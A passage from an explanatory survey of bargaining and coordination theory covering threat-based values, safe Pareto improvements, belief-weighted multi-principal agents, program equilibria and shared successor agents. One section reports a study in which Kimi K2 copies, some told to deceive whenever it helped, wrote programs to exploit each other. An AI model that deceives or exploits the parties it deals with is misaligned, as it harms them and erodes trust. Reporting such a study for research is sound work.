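| Firms 1 and 2 | 6 against 0 | 6 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 8 against 4 | 4 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 8 against 4 | 4 |
| All three firms | 12 | 12 |

Firm 1's threat power is −4 alone, 5 on average in a pair and 12 with everyone. Its value is the average of these three numbers, 13/3, or about 4.33. Firm 2 gets the same, and firm 3 gets about 3.33. The threat of a blockade raises the values of firms 1 and 2 by a third of a unit each, even though the blockade never happens.

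They need a coordinator to make this threat, because neither can block the road alone and each would rather avoid the cost of 1 when the time came to act. Without a way to commit jointly, their threat power as a pair would drop to 4 and every firm would get 4. Uniting helps them here because it creates a new threat, whereas in the joint-bargaining paradox uniting hurts the members when it replaces two vetoes with one.

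Coalition members who disagree about how to share the proceeds can still agree about threats. In Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, raising a coalition's threat power raises every member's value, so all of them want the strongest threat. John Harsanyi found a similar result in 1963, in a model without transferable utility. If two opposing coalitions each let one member choose the coalition's threat, the threats would be the same whichever members chose, even if those members cared only about their own final payoffs.

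When no coalition can affect what outsiders earn, a coalition's threat power is the difference between what it and the outsiders can earn separately, and the value equals the Shapley value. In Nash's game where players 1 and 2 can earn 2/3 without player 3, the formula again gives 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Kohlberg and Neyman's value can therefore be seen as the Shapley value with threats added. It assumes that for every possible coalition, both the members and the outsiders could find a coordinator, which is demanding in a large group.

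### A reward for extortion

Rules based on threats also reward people for becoming dangerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that only player 1 gains an action that gives up 1 of its own payoff to destroy 5 of the other player's. Player 1 threatens to defect and use this action if the talks fail. Player 2 can do no better than threaten to defect, so the disagreement point is (0, −4). Mutual cooperation produces a total of 4, so the surplus is 8. Splitting the surplus equally gives player 1 a final payoff of 4 and player 2 a final payoff of 0, which means player 2 hands over everything it earns from cooperating.

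If both players have the weapon, their threats cancel out and each gets 2 again. Now let the weapon cost 1 and ask whether the players will buy it, given that they will afterwards divide the total by the cooperative-competitive value:

| | Player 2 does not buy | Player 2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not buy** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 buys** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. The rule ensures cooperation after the purchase, but both players buy the weapon and waste half of what cooperation earns them.

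A defender of the rule could answer that it only describes the power people already have. A player with a believable threat has no reason to accept a coordinator that ignores it. The rule may also seem worse in theory than it would be in practice. Most people care at least a little about the harm they do, which makes them less willing to carry out cruel threats, and laws and customs already forbid many threats. But this defence works best when the parties cannot acquire new means of threatening each other. If they can, the choice of rule affects how many they acquire.

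### Ignoring threats

A coordinator could ignore threats that a party would not want to carry out for its own sake. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed the ROSE value in 2022 as a bargaining solution that resists threats, after studying the cooperative-competitive value and its generalisations.

In the examples above, a threat-resistant coordinator takes as its baseline what each party would do in its own interests. If Column plays Left, Row prefers Top to Bottom, so the players stay at 4 and 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player defects but does not give up 1 to hurt the other. The baseline is therefore (1, 1), the division is 2 and 2, and neither player has a reason to buy the weapon. The three firms get 4 each because firms 1 and 2 gain nothing by blocking the road.

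This works only if the parties expect the coordinator to hold firm. Suppose player 1 has already bound itself to use the weapon unless it gets all 4. Player 2 then gets 0 if it gives in and −4 if it refuses, so it would rather give in. A policy of refusing protects player 2 only if player 1 knew about it before making the commitment. If both are bound to incompatible positions, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −4. A coordinator can help by publishing its rule early and leaving its members no power to make side deals with an extortionist.

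Deciding what counts as a threat is also difficult. Workers on strike lose wages to pressure their employer, and a seller who rejects a low but profitable price gives up money too. Ruling out every action that makes the person who takes it worse off would leave both with no way to bargain. One could instead allow people to withhold cooperation but not to do active harm. That requires a baseline for what counts as harm, and the parties may disagree about it.

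Some costly threats also protect cooperation. In the public goods game where the pot doubles, for example, the mediator deters members from leaving by threatening an action that would also cost the remaining members money. A coordinator that ignored all such threats could no longer stop members from benefiting from the others' contributions without contributing themselves.

### Making conflict harmless

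In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for ways to limit the damage from failed bargaining without deciding who deserves what. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, discover oil in the desert between them. Each lets a representative decide whether to demand or yield the desert. Both would send an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

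Each country trusts its representative to choose better than it could itself. But neither country knows how the representatives will choose, and they may not even be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes. They therefore cannot calculate the default's expected value and use it to agree on something that is better on average. They need a change that makes neither of them worse off, whatever the representatives would have done.

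The proposed solution forbids both representatives from raising an army and changes how they score the outcomes. Each can still demand the desert by sending only a leader. If both do, nobody fights, but the representatives must score this harmless clash as badly as war. In the illustrative payoffs below, Aliceland's comes first.

| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies | Scores the representatives use without armies |
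|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The scores in the last column match the payoffs with armies, so the representatives have the same reasons to demand or yield. If Bob would have yielded under the threat of war, he still yields. The only change is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −5. If the representatives knew that a clash was harmless and scored it that way, they might demand the desert more often, and one of the countries could end up worse off than under the default.

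Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The new instructions must be certain to give every original player at least as much as the default, not just on average. To prove that a change is safe, they assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

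The second assumption is plausible for two copies of the same computer program given matching games, but less so for people. A game still counts as matching after one player's payoffs are doubled, but the doubling can turn an equal split of money into an unequal one. The experiments on disagreement payoffs suggest that many people would notice this difference and act on it. The oil example avoids the problem because the scores are identical, but other safe improvements may need to rescale the scores.

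As with the flexible divorce lawyers, each side's instructions must also depend on the other's; otherwise, one country could send an army against a disarmed neighbour. The model assumes that the instructions are public and binding. It also assumes that the representatives have no aims of their own, so Alice treats a harmless clash as a disaster when told to.

Sometimes only one side needs to change its instructions. In another example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The players prefer different projects, but the robots work better when both are on the same one. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal from a shared resource, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. If player 1 forbids its robot to steal, robot 2 can stop guarding the resource.

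However, this might change which project the robots settle on, and player 2 could lose more from that than it gains from the extra efficiency. Player 1 therefore also tells its robot to score the projects as if the guarding were still going on. For example, robot 1 assigns 4 to working with robot 2 on the first project, which is player 1's payoff when robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards on that project. The robots then have the same reasons to choose each project as before, and both players benefit from the time saved.

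Under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem is much easier if the players can invent new actions for their representatives and attach any achievable payoffs to them.

Safe improvements do not remove the reward for extortion. If Column's representative would have paid Row 0.5 under the old instructions, it still pays under the new ones. Column gains only when its representative refuses and Row's threat now leads to a harmless substitute. Row can accept the change because it keeps the reward, whereas it would lose 0.5 under a rule that ignored its threat.

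The players still have to agree on the substitute. When Aliceland and Bobbesia both demand the desert, they could replace war with an outcome that gives each country 1, or they could give the desert to Aliceland, for payoffs of 2 and 0. Both options are safe improvements on war, which gives each country −5, but the two countries would disagree about which to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat the choice among safe improvements as a separate problem. It is another bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point.

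## One policy for members who want and believe different things

After a coalition's members agree on payoffs, their coordinator still needs a way to decide what to do. The three hauliers may have agreed on 6, 3 and 3, but their dispatcher will face breakdowns and late orders that nobody discussed, and each firm will want something different. The dispatcher needs one objective that covers every case and still reflects the agreed payoffs.

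### A weighted sum of utilities

The best-known answer comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that the members and the coordinator all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the coordinator is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. By Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the coordinator must then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant, which affects no choice):

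*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

The same weights apply in every situation. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that this version of the theorem allows negative weights, so a coordinator could count a sociopath's pleasure against an option. Also requiring the coordinator to prefer whatever all the members prefer rules out negative weights.

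We can see why Pareto optimal policies fit this form by plotting each joint policy as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. The coordinator can toss a biased coin to choose between any two policies, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the region of possible points is convex. Through any Pareto optimal point, we can therefore draw a straight line with no possible point above it. The slope of this line gives the members' weights. If Bob loses two units for each unit Alice gains along the line, Alice's weight is twice Bob's.

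The point that members reach by bargaining also determines their weights. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each member's weight is inversely proportional to that member's gain over the disagreement point. When Bill and Jack bartered, Bill gained 12 and Jack 5, so their weights are in the ratio 1/12 to 1/5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so its weighted value is about 0.17 if Bill gets it and 0.2 if Jack does. A coordinator that maximised the weighted sum would therefore give it to Jack, as Nash's solution does.

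Fallback payoffs affect the weights through these gains. Suppose two members can reach any pair of payoffs whose squares add up to 100 or less. If both have a fallback of 0, each gets 7.07 and the weights are equal. If the first member's fallback rises to 3.5, the payoffs become 8 and 6, and the weights become 4/7 and 3/7. The member with the better fallback then has more influence over every later decision, including those unrelated to the fallback.

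With transferable utility, the weights don't determine the division. Giving one haulier one more unit always takes exactly one unit from the others, so the weights are equal whatever the fallbacks, and a split of 6, 3 and 3 scores the same as 8, 2 and 2. The dispatcher maximizes the weighted sum by earning the full 12, and the contract has to state separately who gets what.

### When members disagree about the facts

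Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied the case where two players build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about what it will encounter.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

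A coordinator with fixed weights cannot follow the second policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). None of these scores depends on the colour, so in both cases the robot gives everything to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, gives everything to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and splits in between. Whatever the weights, at least one of the two expects no more than 20.

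Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy has to do two things. It must use each member's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that member, and it must multiply each member's weight by the probability that this member gave to what the coordinator has since observed. With two members, after observations *h*, the coordinator chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*h*) × *E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*h*) × *E*₂[*U*₂]

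Here *P*₁(*h*) is the probability member 1 assigned to the observations, given the actions the coordinator took, and *E*₁[*U*₁] is the utility member 1 would now expect from the action. No member treats the coordinator's choices as evidence.

The proof starts from each member's expected utility for a policy, calculated with their own beliefs before anything happens. By the same argument about straight lines, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of these expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might see, in which her payoff after a red cake is multiplied by her probability of red. The robot can choose separately for each colour, so if it sees red, it should maximise the part of the total that concerns red. In that part, Alice's utility is multiplied by her starting weight times 0.9, and Bob's by his starting weight times 0.1.

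In Critch's own version, an imaginary coin decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. The starting weights are the coin's odds. The coordinator cannot see the coin, so it uses Bayes' rule to update these odds on what it observes, and the updated odds become the new weights. If the members share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case.

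For example, suppose the weights start equal and Alice still gives red a probability of 0.9, but Bob now gives it 0.3. The weights in the table are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score if Alice gets all | Score if they split | Score if Bob gets all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Green | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3.75 | 20 | 26.25 |

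If the cake is red, multiplying each member's starting weight by the probability they gave to red yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Bob, which scale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. In advance, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer this policy to a guaranteed 20. Based on their own probabilities, each also expects their weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.69 after the robot sees the cake, although the two weights always add up to 1.

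Critch describes such a policy as a device for settling bets. It keeps settling them for as long as it runs, and the effects on the members' weights accumulate. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, then after five observations that Alice thought were each three times as likely as Bob did, her weight is 243 times his.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, programmed a simple agent of this kind. It moves north, south, east or west on a small grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach a different goal and believes the ice is slippery, so that 20% of moves fail and the agent lands on a neighbouring square.

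When no move could fail, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to principal 1's. Principal 1 had given each move a probability of success of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by about six.

On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero, and the agent went to principal 2's goal. A member who treats an outcome as impossible therefore risks losing all influence in a single step, and can keep some by giving that outcome a small probability.

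Desai and colleagues then asked how the losing principal would see its prospects along the way. From each position, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first slip. The researchers warn that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The experiment shows that the rule can be computed and behaves as the theorem predicts. It used one small grid and two principals whose beliefs and goals the programmers supplied, so it does not show how real members would react. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2018) also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its policy from known models and does not learn from rewards.

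### Members with different patience

Weights may also have to change when members agree on every probability but discount the future at different rates. In an example from Pitis, someone can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10%.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
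| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day only. But if the person adds up the two values with the same weights tomorrow, one more day of play again comes out best. If this happens every day, the person never starts the work, which is the worst plan in the table.

The two goals could belong to two owners of a household robot. Pitis proves that when members may discount at different rates, a coordinator whose rewards depend only on the present situation cannot in general both respect their preferences and keep to its plans. Its rewards must also depend on the past. In the example, the coordinator would cut the weight on play by half each day and the weight on work by a tenth. On the second day, working at once then scores 2.70, slightly more than the 2.68 for playing once more. Over time, the more patient member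 gets nearly all the influence, however good the other's predictions are.

### Holding the losers to the policy

Alice and Bob both accept the bet on the cake because each expects to win. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would like to renegotiate. If either of them could insist on a split after seeing the colour, the winner would never get more than half, and both would be back to 20. The members therefore have to stay bound after the bets are settled. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that such contracts help only if the members are still willing to honour them then.

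Guaranteeing each member at least its fallback payoff does not solve this problem. The theorem compares policies by what members expect when they sign, but a member who has lost several bets compares what the policy now offers with what leaving would bring. Critch and Russell leave this situation to future work, including the possibility that members keep some control over the system they built. Members who had irrevocably handed over their resources could not leave, even if tempted.

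A coalition is easier to hold together if its coordinator uses fixed weights. The coordinator splits the cake whatever its colour, so neither Alice nor Bob loses anything when they see it. But in Critch's original example, each expects, by their own estimates, to get 7 less from the split than from the bet. Fixed weights may also prevent an agreement. If each could get 24 by refusing, both would accept the bet, which they value at 27, but no fixed weights would give both of them more than 20.

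Critch is mainly concerned with two countries that could either deploy a powerful AI system jointly or race to build rival ones. He cares about Pareto optimality because a joint policy that is needlessly bad for one country might be worse for it than not cooperating, and so lead to the race.

### Lying about beliefs

Applying the rule also requires knowing what the members believe and want. Critch notes that Alice has a reason to exaggerate her fallback so that Bob will agree to give her a larger starting weight, and that players may misreport their beliefs too. One NeurIPS reviewer was more optimistic, and thought members would want to supply an accurate model because the policy rewards accuracy.

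The cake example shows that a member can gain by misreporting beliefs. Suppose Bob gives red a probability of 0.3 but reports 0.5, while Alice reports her true 0.9 and the weights start equal. After red, Alice's weight is only 0.64. Giving her the whole cake scores 19.3 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits it. After green, Bob still gets everything. By his real beliefs, Bob expects 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27, compared with 21 if he reports honestly. Alice expects 18, which is less than the 20 she would get from always splitting.

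Bob gains because he knows where the robot's decision changes, and he moves his report just far enough to avoid the worst outcome. A member who knew less about the others' beliefs would find this harder. But Critch's theorem assumes that the members know one another's beliefs before they choose the policy, and a liar needs that same knowledge. Even honest members might struggle to report their beliefs accurately, since few people could state precise probabilities for everything a machine might observe.

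### Whether a bet is a real gain

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet and agree to it, but at least one of them must be wrong about the odds. If they shared any single probability for red, their combined expected payoff would be 30 from the bet, compared with 40 from a split.

A duel raises the same problem. Suppose each of two rivals values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure of winning. Each expects a gain of 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, argued in a 1997 paper that such agreement is spurious because it combines conflicting wishes with conflicting beliefs. He concluded that the Pareto principle is too broad if it requires society to respect such agreement.

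Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower principle. They argue that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot, so a change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of probabilities could justify everyone's preference. The bet on the cake fails this test because Alice needs a probability of red above 2/3 and Bob needs one below 1/3. If Alice liked only red cake and Bob only green, giving the cake away by colour would pass. A coordinator with fixed weights would already do that, because the colour would affect how much each of them values the cake.

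In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) consider a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each member's beliefs. The bet fails by a wide margin, because Alice's expected payoff is only 3 under Bob's beliefs about the colour.

These tests become harder to apply when members cannot settle on exact probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson suggest in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their original test may then be too narrow. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies members who each consider a set of probabilities possible. Even if they all have the same set, one form of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes, and the paper again traces the conflict to spurious unanimity.

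Pitis raises a related objection that applies when the coordinator knows more than its members. Suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. The bet then gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, when the robot could give them 20. The robot would serve them better by using its own probabilities, although they would not think so when they signed.

Critch does not recommend the rule as a fair way to run a shared system. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. Betting on their disagreements makes members more willing to join, but those with mistaken beliefs may later suffer badly. Filan replied that the stock market also rewards better predictions and has remained stable. Critch answered that the market concentrates resources among people and institutions that have the means to predict well, and he worried that a long-lived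 AI system could concentrate influence in the same way. One of the conference's reviewers doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement that is worse overall.

Critch's preferred remedy is for members to share information before they delegate. He argues that a coordinator should generally leave members' preferences alone, but that members can correct one another's beliefs. A member with useful information could even trade it for a larger starting weight. Members may still not reach full agreement. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that rational people cannot knowingly keep disagreeing, but it assumes that they started with the same beliefs and know exactly how their beliefs now differ. Critch considers both assumptions far from realistic.

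Partial agreement can be enough to prevent a harmful bet. In the original cake example, suppose Alice and Bob talk until her probability of red falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and his rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the cake is red, Alice's weight then rises only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake scores 18, which is less than splitting it scores, so the robot splits it.

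## Proving that everyone is bound: readable programs, shared successors and shared keys

A policy that settles bets works only if the losers stay bound, so each member will want to verify that the others cannot back out. If computer programs make the decisions, an obvious way to check is to read the programs.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program instead of an action. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public, with payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own and defects otherwise.

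If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that the trick predates the name and appeared in a 1984 paper by McAfee.

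With more players, everyone submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others hold that player to their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that this method can achieve any outcome that players can produce by randomizing separately and that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The commitment folk theorem later added outcomes that need a joint lottery. In the game where two players each fight or relinquish, a shared coin toss gives each player 5 on average, but randomizing separately can give them at most 3.125 each.

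If two players submit different programs at once, the others' programs punish only the first one on the list, so Tennenholtz's theorem gives no protection against groups that deviate together. The players also have to agree on the program's text beforehand. If two players each submit a version in their own favour, the texts differ and both defect.

### Different text, same intentions

Testing whether two programs have identical text is fragile. If one player's file contains an extra blank line, both programs defect, although both players wanted to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a C++ program and a Python program that defect against each other even if they follow the same rule. Each player could list several acceptable texts, but would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

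A more robust program looks for a proof about what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length, cooperates if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

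Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on the other finding the same kind of proof. Both can succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that if a proof system can prove that some statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The two copies meet this condition, because if a short enough proof of their cooperation existed, both would find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that the proof exists, provided the programs search far enough. Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this theory in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

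Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that always do so never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a solution in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If the probability is 5%, two such programs need about 20 runs on average before one cooperates outright and the chain ends. This works even if the other program is too complicated to analyse. But with three players, each run starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

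All these methods assume that each program can read all of the other. In practice, a party may be able to test the other side's program but not read it, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of what the other might be, with a probability for each possibility. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation increased as the programs had more information about each other.

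### Language models that read and write code

Most people could not analyse another party's program well enough to rely on it, but they could ask a language model to do it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models can do this, using 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies from a public library. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. A strategy's name can reveal the answer, so the researchers also tested the models with these names hidden and, in the hardest version, with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

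| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models made more mistakes with strategies that use randomness. Newer models are much better at programming, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. But average accuracy on this test overstates how well a model would protect a coalition. The programmers who wrote the library had no reason to mislead anyone, while a party that wants to cheat can search for programs that the other side's model misjudges.

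Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. In every stage, each copy read the opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote its own program to play ten rounds. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive whenever it helped.

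All three types generally earned most when they played against the cooperative type. The other two took moderate advantage of it, and the deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread through a population, a population of cooperative copies and one of deceptive copies were each stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

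However, these results do not show that models can sustain cooperation by reading code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Such strategies can work in repeated games even if the players can't read each other's programs. In a single-round game, cooperation would depend entirely on the code.

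### Building a shared successor

Reading an agent's program is useful only if that program controls the agent. An agent could display a cooperative program and run a different one. Tim Freeman, who took part in online discussions about advanced AI, proposed a way for an artificial agent to prove what it runs. The agent and the other party build a new machine to replace the agent, and both watch which program goes into it. The old agent then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down, so the other party never has to find out what the old agent was running.

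The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that two agents could build a single replacement for both. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each lacks information the other has. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the new company's owners must keep making sure that its staff work in their interests.

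Dai thought that artificial agents could merge without this lasting burden by building a new agent together, a shared successor. They would first bargain over its decision procedure, then build it while each of them watches, transfer all their resources to it, and shut down. They would only need to check once, during construction, that the successor would pursue the weighted sum of utilities they had agreed on. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying which program an existing agent is running.

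Dai argued that if merging is this easy, a whole society of artificial agents might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Agents that cannot merge but can modify themselves could all adopt the same objective instead, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they do. That process might stop when only two blocs are left, because no third party would remain to check the last agreement.

In a later post, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to July 2009, Dai claimed that proving one's program and merging need the same technology, which he called secure joint construction. Freeman's procedure becomes a merger if the second agent also gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down. Dai conjectured that both methods also allow the same agreements. Agents that knew one another's programs would probably all switch to the same decision procedure, and machines that share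 a procedure can be seen as one machine in several places.

In the discussion, Dai sketched a model of how this applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. The players then decide whether to hand their moves to their machine. In equilibrium, both send a program that cooperates if both players hand over their moves and defects otherwise. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma followed the same rule, but the players build this machine themselves and can watch what goes into it.

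A joint machine can also toss a coin for its members. If the programs stay separate, their owners can hold a jointly controlled lottery, but an owner who sees the other's pick before choosing can decide the result, so they need to choose at the same moment or use cryptography.

### Objections to the handover

Dai acknowledged that his proposal assumed technology that did not exist, and other participants doubted it would work even in principle. One argued that as two agents become more advanced, each gets better at faking evidence about itself, so neither would ever believe the other. The reply was that neither agent has to prove anything about itself, because only the new machine matters and both can inspect it from the start.

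That reply deals with the risk of a false program, but the builders could see every part of the real one and still be unable to predict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast code, which people can inspect and test, with the opaque weights of a neural network. If the successor is a neural network, builders who watch its construction know which network they have, but not whether it will pursue the agreed objective in every situation.

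A member could also hold back some of its resources. Dai proposed writing the successor's program so that nobody gains by this. If Bob fails to transfer, the successor acts exactly as Alice would have acted alone, and if Alice fails to transfer, it acts as Bob would have. It carries out the joint plan only after both have transferred. This works against an open refusal, but the successor can respond only to what it can observe. If one of the hauliers secretly keeps one of its ten lorries, the successor will treat the transfer as complete.

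The transfer must also be observable and irrevocable. One participant pointed out that other agents may still be loyal to the original members, so their promises have to be trustworthy too. For example, a haulage firm's drivers might keep taking orders from their old boss after the firm has formally given up its lorries. Some resources, such as licences or obligations to outsiders, may be hard to transfer or impossible to divide.

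Someone also has to transfer their resources first. If Alice transfers everything and the successor immediately starts working for both of them, Bob can enjoy the benefits and keep his own resources. Agreeing to shut down at the same moment does not help, because each would do better by waiting. Some participants suggested transferring resources gradually, but each step still puts some of the resources at risk.

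Dai's conditional program removes most of this risk. Until Bob transfers, the successor works for Alice alone, so she loses little by going first. This works only if the successor serves her interests as well as she did and she is willing to shut down before she knows whether Bob will follow.

Even a perfect handover does not settle how the gains are divided. If Alice can prove what she has committed to before Bob has committed to anything, she can bind herself to an agreement that gives her almost everything. Bob's best reply is then to accept, as in the case of the player who committed to using a weapon. The technology that makes agreements binding also makes threats binding. Other participants answered that Bob could refuse to treat such a commitment as fixed, but they did not agree on how he should respond.

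### One successor or several copies

Alice and Bob could also remain separate agents and each go through Freeman's procedure. Their replacements would both run a protocol for keeping agreements but would otherwise have the same aims and resources as the agents they replaced. Each replacement's side of an agreement would take effect only once the other agent had also gone through the procedure. One participant called this arrangement equivalent to a merger in every way.

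A shared successor and separate replacements can support the same agreements in theory, but they need different checks. If five agents build one successor, they all watch a single construction, whereas if they stay separate, the other four agents have to watch each of the five constructions. Later, the replacements must also tell each other from impostors and coordinate their decisions over a distance. Dai preferred to analyse a single successor because it avoids these complications, but he thought that agents would find ways to solve them if a distributed arrangement suited them better.

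A fault in a single successor affects everyone's resources at once, and the original agents are no longer there to correct it. If each agent has a separate replacement, a fault in one replacement leaves the others running, although a mistake in the shared protocol would still affect them all.

People cannot replace themselves in this way, but they can build a successor to take over their assets. In an example from the discussion, two people program a robot together and give it everything they own before they die. Their agreement then binds the robot, even though nobody has verified what either person wanted.

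### Attestation by secure hardware

Existing hardware can partly replace the watching that Freeman wanted the other party to do. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is inside.

When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code, a short string that changes if the code changes, and signs it with the chip's secret key. A member can check the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of the program everyone agreed on. Like Tennenholtz's program, this test accepts only an exact match, so members must settle on one version of the code.

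Attestation reduces the number of parties that members have to trust, but not to zero. With AMD's version, members do not need to trust the cloud company that runs the machine, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that they still need to trust AMD. AMD must not have hidden a back door in the chip, it must keep its root keys secret, and its firmware must not have flaws that an attacker can use.

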